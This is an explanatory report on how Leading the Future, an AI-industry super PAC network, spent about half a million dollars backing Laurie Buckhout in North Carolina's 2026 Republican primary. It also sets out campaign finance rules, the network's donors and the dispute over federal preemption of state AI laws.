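# Leading the Future's advertising in the 2026 congressional primaries

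## Super PACs, primaries and the dispute over who should regulate AI

Leading the Future is a network of US political spending groups funded mainly by AI investors and executives. In February 2026 it announced half a million dollars of advertising for Laurie Buckhout, a former Defense Department official seeking the Republican nomination to run against Donald Davis, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina. Fox News (2026) called the purchase the network's first major campaign spending, though *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) had reported advertisements about candidates in Texas and New York two months earlier.

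Leading the Future wants a single federal rulebook for AI to override separate state laws, which is known as preemption. This would take an act of Congress, and the Buckhout advertising was part of an effort to elect members who would vote for one.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

American Mission, the arm of the network that spends in Republican races, bought the ads. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts its total for Buckhout in the primary at $509,067, based on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects spending reports and enforces federal campaign finance law. Individuals could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to PolicyRisk, so Buckhout's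 own campaign would have needed about 145 donors giving the maximum to match American Mission's spending.

Super PACs resulted from two court rulings in 2010. Congress has not amended campaign finance law to recognize them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

*Citizens United v. FEC* concerned a nonprofit corporation that wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton free on demand shortly before the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for broadcasts about a candidate so close to a vote, and from paying at any time for speech that expressly urged a candidate's election or defeat. The Supreme Court struck down both bans, though it could have ruled on the film alone. This freed corporations to make independent expenditures, meaning spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate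 without coordination with any campaign. Decades earlier, the Court had allowed limits on contributions to candidates because a donor might give money in exchange for a promise. The majority now held that independent spending does "not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". According to the FEC's summary, the ruling left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates, and the Court upheld disclosure requirements.

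Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the $5,000 cap on what each individual could give to SpeechNow.org, a group formed to pool money for independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. A lower court had taken the opposite view, finding, according to the FEC's account of the case, that "nominally independent" groups with close ties to the parties were well placed to sell access to politicians. Critics of super PACs still make much the same objection, since a candidate can be grateful for an advertisement without having helped to plan it.

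The FEC applied the rulings that July, when the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked whether it could set up a committee of this kind. The FEC's *AO 2010-09* (2010) allowed such a committee to take unlimited gifts from individuals, even gifts that the donor meant for advertisements about one particular candidate. Companies and labor unions may now give without limit too. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not give at all, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

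The legal case for unlimited money therefore depends on independence, so the FEC's definition of it matters a good deal. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test, and an advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for it. Its content must be of a certain kind, such as an open call to vote for a candidate, or any mention of a House candidate in the candidate's district within 90 days of the election. The third part concerns conduct, meaning the buyer's dealings with the campaign.

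A super PAC's advertisement just before a primary will nearly always meet the payment and content tests for coordination, so whether it counts as coordinated depends on the conduct test. An advertisement meets that test if the buyer acts at the campaign's request, or suggests the advertisement and the campaign assents. It also meets the test if the campaign takes a material part in choosing the message, audience, outlet or timing, or tells the buyer about its plans and needs in a substantial discussion. The test can also be met if a consultant or former employee who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days passes such information to the buyer. The law treats a coordinated advertisement as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

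The exceptions to the coordination rules are broad. A campaign can use its public website to post the points it wants voters to hear, and a super PAC may base an advertisement on them. One consulting firm can work for both if it keeps the two teams apart under a written policy. Candidates may also answer questions about legislation, as long as nobody discusses the campaign's plans. A group such as Leading the Future can therefore ask candidates where they stand on state AI laws, and spend money based on their answers, without breaking the rules.

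Advocacy groups that want stricter rules say enforcement has been weak for years. One such group, the Campaign Legal Center (2023), wrote that the FEC had "virtually never enforced its coordination rules" since *Citizens United*. Its *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) adds that recent decisions let candidates work openly with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing.

The FEC could not enforce the rules against either side of the AI dispute at any point in the 2026 campaign, because it lacked the four members it needs to act. According to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), it had been short of that number since May 1, 2025. Garrett (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explains that without a quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law. The law itself stays in effect, a restored commission can pursue old violations, and the Justice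 Department can still prosecute crimes. On December 2, a month after the general election, Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, counted more than 300 waiting cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing them. A Senate committee had only just sent two nominees to the full chamber.

### What the public learns, and when

Committees still filed reports, because the FEC's staff can receive them without a vote of the commissioners. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* gives two deadlines. Through the 20th day before an election, a committee whose independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000 must report them by the end of the second day after the advertisement appears. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the report is due by the end of the day after the advertisement appears. For North Carolina's March 3 primary, the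 tighter rule applied from February 12.

These 24- and 48-hour reports show who spent the money, how much, and for or against whom, but not where the money came from. The committee discloses that in its regular reports, which can come after the election. Leading the Future (2026) filed its report for January through March on April 15, six weeks after Buckhout's primary.

According to the Congressional Research Service, super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, for example when a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private gives to a super PAC. Both of the AI networks in the 2026 elections had such a nonprofit. Leading the Future had Build American AI, and its rival Public First, which favors stronger AI safeguards, had Public First Action. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action is publicly known because the AI company announced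 it, according to The Texas Tribune.

### Why half a million dollars can matter in a primary

In a primary, a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections. If 40,000 people vote in a House primary and 300,000 vote in the same district in November, $500,000 in spending comes to $12.50 per voter in the primary and about $1.70 per voter in the general election.

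Those primary voters also have less information to help them choose. In November most people can choose by party without knowing much about either candidate. In a Republican primary every candidate is a Republican, often one few voters have heard of, and a month of television advertisements may be most of what voters ever learn. This is most true of open seats, where the incumbent is not running. Several candidates then start out almost unknown, and a single outside group can supply a large part of what voters see. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Chris Gober's behalf when he ran for an open seat in central Texas in March 2026.

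Many districts are also safe seats, which one party can expect to win easily in November, so the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress. One is the Lubbock district in west Texas, where the Tribune expected the Republican nominee to be heavily favored in November. Tom Sell, another of American Mission's candidates, won 40% of the primary vote there, more than double the share of any rival. Texas requires a majority, so he still faced a runoff between the top two candidates. A few thousand Republican voters can decide who holds such a seat, possibly for many years.

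In North Carolina's 1st district, by contrast, the winner of the Republican primary still had to beat a sitting Democrat, so American Mission's spending in March could at most help nominate a candidate with a chance of winning the seat.

### The fight over state AI laws

States had been writing AI laws before anyone spent money on these primaries. By July 2025 nearly 100 were in force and nearly 1,000 more were under consideration, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. That summer Republicans in Congress tried to stop them all with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed as part of a budget bill.

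Special Senate rules keep provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes how Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, replaced the flat ban with a requirement that states pause their AI laws if they wanted additional federal money for broadband. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared for state laws on child safety and privacy, then got Cruz to shorten the pause to five years and add some exemptions. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and on July 1 the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

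The 99-1 margin overstates the opposition to the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Still, the opposition crossed party lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, a release from the committee's Democrats, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the responsible House committee, promised to keep trying. Leading the Future launched the following month.

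Meanwhile, states continued to regulate AI. On September 29, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53. Its main requirement is that companies that train models above a set amount of computing power publish a safety framework (Tjan, 2025, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*). New York followed on December 19 with the RAISE Act, a similar law for developers of the largest models. Its wording was still not final when spending on the primaries began, because a bill of January 6, 2026 would bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). Colorado had passed a different kind of law in 2024, against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire or lend to.

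Eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days solely to challenge such laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose part of their broadband money, much as under Cruz's plan. Trump also asked for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, most data center rules, and those on states' own use of AI. By asking for a bill, he in effect acknowledged that a president can sue states and withhold some grants but cannot repeal a state law by order. Congress had just declined to override such laws itself.

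The order also summarizes the industry's argument. Fifty sets of state rules make a "patchwork", and the cost of complying falls hardest on start-ups, which cannot spread the legal bills over billions in revenue as Google can. State laws also affect people in other states, because a company that offers one model nationwide may have to build it to suit the strictest state, whose legislators people elsewhere did not elect. The complaint about Colorado is weaker. Trump warns in the order that the state's law "may even force AI models to produce false results", but he gives no example.

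The patchwork of state AI laws is worse on some subjects than on others. For developers of the most powerful models, California and New York were converging, and DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) suggests that the two states might together create a de facto national standard. That would answer the complaint about fifty different regimes but strengthen the complaint that a couple of states are governing everyone else. Laws on other subjects clearly varied. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen further AI bills that Newsom signed or vetoed that year, on matters from companion chatbots to algorithmic pricing.

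Defenders of state laws pointed out that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and little at all beyond rules on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Suspending state laws would therefore replace some protection with none. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many existing laws, including, as Duffy noted in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, rules on sexual and political deepfakes. States can also act faster than a deadlocked Congress and fit the rules to local needs. This side has some support from a Gallup poll that Gold cites, in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, though the wording doesn't specify which government should do it.

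Both networks would accept a national law, but they disagreed about how much it should have to contain before the states gave up their own. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied being against state laws and pointed out that the group supported the final, softer version of the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, the head of Public First Action, said that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress first produced a comprehensive federal approach.

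## August 2025 to January 2026: the network is founded and funded

Leading the Future grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Both companies had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, 2025). Lehane had earlier helped launch Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. He also advised Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on political giving. Brockman has said that his giving serves OpenAI's mission.

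The main committee registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, and American Mission followed on August 20. The network launched publicly on August 25 with a promised budget of $100 million. It would support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI", according to the press release quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). It would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, and the politicians who backed them. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York and California were close to adopting their laws on the most powerful AI models.

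Two political consultants, one from each party, run the network. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. When the network launched, he was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake. Before Public First existed, the two told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that their group would be the "counterforce".

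### The Fairshake method

Leading the Future openly copied Fairshake. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) described the aim as defeating candidates who favor stricter regulation, but attacking them is only part of the method.

The strategy begins with raising far more money than any single race requires. The crypto industry supplied almost half of all corporate donations to political committees in the 2024 election cycle, according to a New Yorker article summarized in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. The network then makes the total public so that members of Congress know about it before they decide how to vote. Most will never be the subject of an advertisement, but none can be sure of that. Fairshake's main committee still had $191 million at the end of 2025, according to FEC totals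 (2026), and its two party arms spent only about $3.3 million on candidates that year.

When the spending starts, much of it goes to friendly candidates in both parties. Many of them would probably win anyway, so the network gets a good record to cite and some grateful members whichever party controls Congress. It also spends heavily on attacking a few opponents. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost the primary. It also helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

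Few people choose a senator for his or her views on digital tokens, so Fairshake's advertisements were mostly about other subjects that seemed likely to sway voters in each race. Legislators who watch a colleague lose still know who paid for the advertisements and why.

Neither defeat is strong evidence that the advertisements decided the outcome. Porter faced Adam Schiff, who had more money, and Brown ran in a state that Donald Trump carried by about 11 points on the same day. The defeats may still scare other politicians if they believe that Fairshake's money made the difference.

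It was less clear that the method would work for AI. Crypto was a niche subject in 2024, while AI was already part of most people's lives by late 2025. A Pew poll that Gold cites found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI and "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it". Carson was describing a competitor, but the problem he raised is real, because an industry that attacks a candidate for wanting to regulate an unpopular technology may help that candidate.

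### How the money moves

The main committee, also called Leading the Future, collects nearly all the money that donors give to the network's super PACs. It bought no candidate advertising in 2025. It passes money to American Mission for Republican races and to Think Big for Democratic ones. The Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) notes that the mission statements on the two groups' websites are almost identical apart from the party's name.

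Dividing the work by party is useful because federal law requires an advertisement to name the group that paid for it, and a Republican in a primary would not want help from a committee that also buys advertisements for Democrats. American Mission has no record of buying advertisements for Democrats, although its money comes from the same account as Think Big's.

Leading the Future sent each of them $5 million on December 15, 2025, and another $5 million on February 24, 2026, a week before the first primaries, according to Transformer. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it gave each a further $10 million between April and June. It also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state races. American Mission's FEC reports therefore list mainly Leading the Future as a donor, and anyone who wants to know where the money originally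 came from has to check Leading the Future's own reports.

Build American AI, the nonprofit led by Nathan Leamer, can keep its donors private. In late October 2025, a person familiar with its plans told Axios that it would spend "eight figures" by the spring on advertisements supporting federal AI legislation (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*). Such advertisements can name a candidate and praise or criticize the candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group generally has to file only a yearly tax return that gives the total it raised.

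Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a $500,000 donation to Build American AI on October 9, 2025, the only gift to the group on the public record. NOTUS can be read as putting that gift at $5 million. If Build American AI kept to its eight-figure plan, which means at least $10 million, at least $9.5 million came from sources that nobody has to disclose.

### Who gave

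The super PACs do have to name their donors, and there are very few of them.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient | Type of gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future | Company, credited half each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | August 22, 2025 | Leading the Future | Company |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future | Personal |
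| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future | Personal |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big | Personal |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | By December 31, 2025 | American Mission | Company |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $25 million | February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future | Credited half each to Andreessen and Horowitz |

Perplexity makes an AI search engine, Conway is a technology investor, and Lonsdale Enterprises appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir. The dates of Conway's gift and the February gifts come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of political spending by technology companies.

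Donors gave the three super PACs a total of $50.85 million in 2025. About 98% of it came from one venture capital firm and one married couple, which made the network dependent on them. The February gift was the last large one on Citation Needed's list. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the main committee had received no new donations between July and September.

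The 2025 filing lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, though NOTUS wrote that the two men gave personally. Two further entries, marked "partnership attribution", assign $12.5 million of the same money to each man. The Campaign Legal Center seems to have missed this duplication. Its complaint lists $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder, and so puts contributions from "a handful of ultrawealthy tech investors" at more than $125 million. The main committee had received about $75 million from all its donors by the end of March 2026.

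OpenAI itself gave nothing to these super PACs, although journalists often call the network OpenAI-backed. The company's president and his wife supplied a third of the main committee's money, and its chief lobbyist took part in the founding talks. The filings could not show whether OpenAI gave to Build American AI.

### Announced money and filed money

Leading the Future always announced sums well above those it reported in its filings. When it described itself in August 2025 as a $100 million effort, its main committee had received $25.1 million, all of it three days earlier. The Brockmans' gifts arrived in September. In late October, Axios wrote that the group had announced it had "raised" $100 million, but its donors had put only half of that into the main committee.

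On January 30, 2026, the network said it and its affiliated groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. The main committee's filing, released the same day, showed total receipts of $50.3 million, including about $210,000 in bank interest. The super PACs' combined cash was $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

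Some of the difference must be money in groups that do not report to the FEC, chiefly Build American AI. That could account for the missing $20 million in cash, but it is harder to explain the rest this way. If $125 million had arrived and $70 million remained, the network had spent $55 million in a little over four months. The three super PACs paid out only about $900,000 of that, excluding transfers within the network. Build American AI would have had to spend about $54 million by New Year, less than three months after its first known donation. It seems much more likely that donors had pledged a large part of the $125 million but not yet paid it. The $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave in February may have been one of these pledges.

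Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network raised its announced total to more than $140 million in April. Known donations to the super PACs were then about $76 million. Leading the Future's main committee had $51.1 million at the end of March, still a large sum for House primaries.

Legislators may fear pledged money about as much as money in the bank, at least until someone reads the filings, even though pledges can't pay for television time. A network that relied on the Fairshake method therefore had good reason to announce the larger figure, which included pledges.

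### Trouble with the White House

Leading the Future and the Trump administration wanted much the same AI policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, expected the network to side mostly with David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto. But on October 24, 2025, NBC News reported that the new super PAC had irked the White House, in a story whose headline included the words "slap in the face". The network planned to help Democrats as well as Republicans in an election that could cost Trump his majority in Congress, and one of its two leaders had worked for Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

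The quarrel did not change the administration's position, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws seven weeks later. But his allies wanted an organization of their own. At the end of March 2026, Sacks welcomed Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, who said it had $100 million. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose. Almost three months later, there was still little sign of the group, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*.

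### Public First

By the end of November 2025, former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, had founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. They wanted stronger AI safeguards, more openness from AI companies about their models, and limits on exports of advanced AI chips.

Public First Action, a nonprofit, works alongside three super PACs in a structure similar to Leading the Future's. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. In February 2026 the groups planned to back 30 to 50 candidates and hoped to raise $75 million.

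Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action its $20 million that month. It later said that the donation could not be used for election advertising. The gift could still help in elections indirectly, because a group with $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on candidates.

People at Anthropic also gave money that can pay for election advertising. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, contributed $1 million to the network. Axios reported that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed on nearly as much. Earlier, a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe had each given Defending Our Values between $1,000 and $100,000. Like Leading the Future's donors, Anthropic and its staff have a financial interest in the rules Congress writes for AI.

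Carson said in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor, so if his figure is right, at least $30 million came from people or companies that the public cannot identify. No FEC filing confirms his figure or Leading the Future's $140 million. The three super PACs together held less than $3 million at the end of March.

By this measure, Leading the Future was the more transparent of the two networks, since publicly named donors had given more than half of the total it announced. For Public First, the share was probably below half, even counting the $20 million that Anthropic chose to announce. Neither network disclosed who was funding its nonprofits, though both could have.

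Meta, the owner of Facebook, had also started a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to oppose state AI laws.

### The first candidate advertisements

In November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not close to being the front-runner then, and that the attention gave his campaign "a nice boost".

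The first two advertisements came out in the second week of December, just before Trump signed his order. American Mission's ad promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC and was running for the open seat in central Texas. It did not mention AI. Think Big's ad attacked Bores for wanting states to regulate AI, whereas Fairshake's ads had usually avoided its own issue, cryptocurrency. The network told Gold that both ads were part of a seven-figure campaign for the Texas and New York primaries.

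The network spent little of that budget before the end of the year. American Mission reported $243,525 in independent expenditures for 2025 and Think Big reported $118,350, according to the FEC. When Think Big ran its first advertisement, it had received only Conway's $500,000 and nothing yet from its parent. The Texas Tribune (2026), citing the media tracking firm AdImpact, reported that American Mission had spent about $372,000 airing the Gober advertisement in Texas by the March primary.

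At the end of January, the network had still entered only these two congressional races. It told NOTUS that it would announce new targets "in the near future".

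## February and March 2026: the advertising for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina

In the first week of February, Leading the Future told Fox News that it was spending half a million dollars on advertising for Laurie Buckhout, one of five Republicans running in North Carolina's 1st congressional district. Early voting began on February 12, and the primary was on March 3.

### A district redrawn to elect a Republican

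The 1st district covers the rural northeast of the state, from the Virginia border to the coast. It includes some of North Carolina's poorest counties, and a Black representative has held the seat since 1992, according to NOTUS's *Laurie Buckhout Will Face Rep. Don Davis* (2026). Don Davis, a moderate Democrat, was in his second term. In 2024 he beat Buckhout by 186,341 votes to 180,034, according to Ballotpedia's *Laurie Buckhout*. A Libertarian won 9,949 votes, more than Davis's margin over Buckhout.

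Republican state legislators redrew the district in October 2025. The new lines raised President Trump's share of its 2024 vote from about 51% to more than 55%, according to WHQR's *Laurie Buckhout wins GOP Congressional primary to set up rematch* (2026). The election forecasters Cook Political Report and Sabato's Crystal Ball rated the seat "Lean Republican" throughout the primary campaign, according to Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 1st Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)*. The Republican nominee would start as a slight favorite but would face a congressman who had already won twice in territory that Trump carried.

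Buckhout retired from the Army as a colonel after 26 years. She then founded Corvus Consulting, an electronic warfare and cyberspace firm, and sold it in 2019 for $9 million, according to The Assembly (2026), a North Carolina news magazine. Two years later she moved from Virginia to Edenton, a town in the district. After her 2024 defeat she worked on cyber policy in the Trump administration. NOTUS reports that she was an assistant national cyber director at the White House until October 2025, but her WinRed fundraising page, *Donate Today to Send Laurie Buckhout to Congress!*, gives her title as "Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy", a Defense Department post.

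Buckhout was the last of the five to enter the race. Earlier in 2025 she had ruled out another campaign because of her health. She changed her mind after the legislature redrew the district, her health improved, and her main local ally dropped out. She announced her candidacy in mid-December.

Buckhout's strongest rival was Asa Buck, the sheriff of Carteret County since 2006. The other candidates were Bobby Hanig, a state senator; Eric Rouse, a county commissioner who stayed in the race even though the new map had put his home in the neighboring district; and Ashley-Nicole Russell, a family lawyer running for office for the first time. All five promised to support Trump's agenda, but he endorsed none of them. WHQR noted that none voiced a significant disagreement with the others on policy.

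The candidates argued about who belonged in the district and who wanted the job. Buck told The Assembly that Buckhout had said three times in one phone call that she wasn't excited about running. Hanig said Buckhout had offered to make him her chief of staff if he withdrew. Buckhout disputed both accounts.

The race left a lot of room for advertising. The new district covered 23 counties and parts of two more, and even the candidates who held local office had represented only a small part of it. Emerson College Polling's *Economy, immigration top issues among Republican primary voters* (2026) found that 36% of 500 likely Republican primary voters polled on February 6–8 were undecided, less than a month before the vote. Buckhout had 26%, Buck 22% and Hanig 11%.

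### One payment of $509,067

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, explained the purchase to Fox News without saying anything specific to Buckhout. They said they wanted to support lawmakers who would enact "a national regulatory framework" for AI that keeps the United States ahead of China and protects children and other users. They called the purchase "only the beginning" of what they planned for 2026.

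Like many of the candidates Fairshake had backed, Buckhout was already likely to win. She was narrowly ahead in the poll and had far more money than her opponents. Supporting her also let the network help Republicans with one of their best chances to take a seat from the Democrats, which may have been useful after the quarrel with the White House in October.

Fox News also described the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised as "commitments", which supports the view that much of it consisted of pledges.

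American Mission, the network's Republican arm, reported the spending as a single payment. The Campaign Legal Center's table of the group's filings shows $509,067 paid on February 11, the day before early voting began, for "Media Production/Media Placement". The table doesn't name a candidate, but Transformer lists the same sum as American Mission's total for Buckhout in the primary. The only other AI-related money on Transformer's page for the race is $250 that a Google employee gave to her campaign.

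The money for the advertising went to Summit Ridge Media Group, a company formed in October 2025 that became the subject of a complaint to the FEC in May 2026. The filing does not show which firm produced the advertising, which stations carried it, or how much of the money went to television.

### Advertising without AI

American Mission's advertising for Buckhout did not mention AI. In late February, NBC News (2026) reported that super PACs on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation were spending millions on the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina, and that their advertisements there lacked "any reference to artificial intelligence".

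The official record does not include the wording of the advertisements, because the FEC's form for independent expenditures has fields for the payee, date, amount, purpose and candidate, but not for a script (see the filing by another group in this race, 1st Conservative Fund NC, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). Anderson (2026), who covered the primary for The Assembly, summarized the themes of the advertising for Buckhout as her military service, her work on cyber policy and Trump's praise for her in 2024. His summary does not separate the outside groups' advertisements from her own.

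The best-known advertisement in the race came from Buckhout's campaign. It opened with Trump saying "She has been great" and returned to him five more times, though all the clips were from 2024 and he had taken no side in 2026. It aired widely and had nearly a million views on YouTube, according to The Assembly. Buck called her advertising "deceptive". Buckhout replied that she had never claimed a new endorsement.

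American Mission had an obvious reason to leave AI out. When Emerson College Polling asked Republican primary voters in the district to name the state's most important issue, 37% chose the economy and 18% immigration, followed by health care and threats to democracy. AI was not among the answers Emerson reported, even for an open-ended question about the biggest problem in voters' communities. Spending half a million dollars to explain federal preemption to these voters would probably have done little for Buckhout.

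But the omission also meant that viewers could not learn from the advertisements why the group was spending money on the race. The advertisements had to carry American Mission's name, but nothing in that name suggests the AI industry. Other groups in the race had equally uninformative names. The "Thank You For Your Attention To This Matter PAC", named after a phrase Trump uses on social media, got most of its money from Roger Penske, who runs a trucking and auto racing company.

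Buckhout's campaign told voters no more about her views on AI than the ads did. Her website's priorities included border security, the economy and gun rights, according to Ballotpedia, and her seven-point platform from 2024 does not mention AI. In June 2026, the *Laurie Buckhout (NC-01) Research Report* (2026), a file of criticisms compiled by the DCCC, the House Democrats' campaign organization, opened with a long summary of her positions on health care, tariffs and deportations. The summary does not mention AI, although Democrats looking for weaknesses would have had reason to include any promise she had made to the AI industry.

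Buckhout came closest to discussing AI policy when she told The Assembly that Republicans would relieve working families of "some of the government overreach". That is compatible with wanting fewer AI laws, but almost any Republican candidate might say it. As a former cyber policy official she presumably had views on AI, and she may have shared them with the network. But she had made no public commitment that primary voters could judge her by or hold her to later.

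### Was it the "first major campaign spending"?

The filings do not support Fox News's description of the Buckhout purchase. American Mission had already paid $747,550 for independent expenditures by the end of January, all of which must have gone to Chris Gober's race in Texas, the only one it had entered. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, had paid $710,772 in its campaign against Alex Bores in New York. Together, the two committees had spent almost three times as much on those races as American Mission then spent on Buckhout.

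In December, the network told Gold that the Texas and New York advertisements were the "opening phase" of its midterm effort.

Fox's description is accurate if "major" refers to the size of a single payment. The $509,067 payment was the largest that either committee had made by then, above the $354,025 that American Mission paid on January 20. Think Big exceeded it two days later, on February 13, with four payments of $555,568 each, according to the Campaign Legal Center. The Buckhout purchase was also the network's first in a district that both parties had a realistic chance of winning in November.

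### The result

Buckhout won by 3,397 votes, about five percentage points. North Carolina requires a runoff only if no candidate gets more than 30%, so her 39.5% was enough for the nomination. The table compares the official count, from the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *March 03, 2026 Primary Election Results by Contest* (2026), with the Emerson poll taken just before American Mission's payment.

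| Candidate | Poll, February 6–8 | Poll, leaving out undecided voters | Votes on March 3 | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie Buckhout | 26% | 41% | 26,624 | 39.5% |
| Asa Buck | 22% | 34% | 23,227 | 34.5% |
| Bobby Hanig | 11% | 17% | 10,924 | 16.2% |
| Eric Rouse | 5% | 8% | 3,626 | 5.4% |
| Ashley-Nicole Russell | Not given | Not given | 2,975 | 4.4% |

American Mission spent $19.12 for each vote Buckhout received, or $7.56 for each of the 67,376 votes cast in the Republican primary. The same amount would have been $1.35 per vote in the 2024 general election, when 376,324 people voted in the district under its old lines. Only about 19.7% of registered voters statewide took part in the March election, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2026).

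### How much of the money was American Mission's

Buckhout would have had plenty of advertising without the network. She lent her campaign $2,001,000 when she entered the race. Her committee, Laurie Buckhout for Congress, spent $606,135 between January 1 and February 11 and still had $1,544,249 in the bank, according to its pre-primary FEC report. She had raised $143,397 from individual donors, less than either Buck or Hanig, so her financial lead came from her own money.

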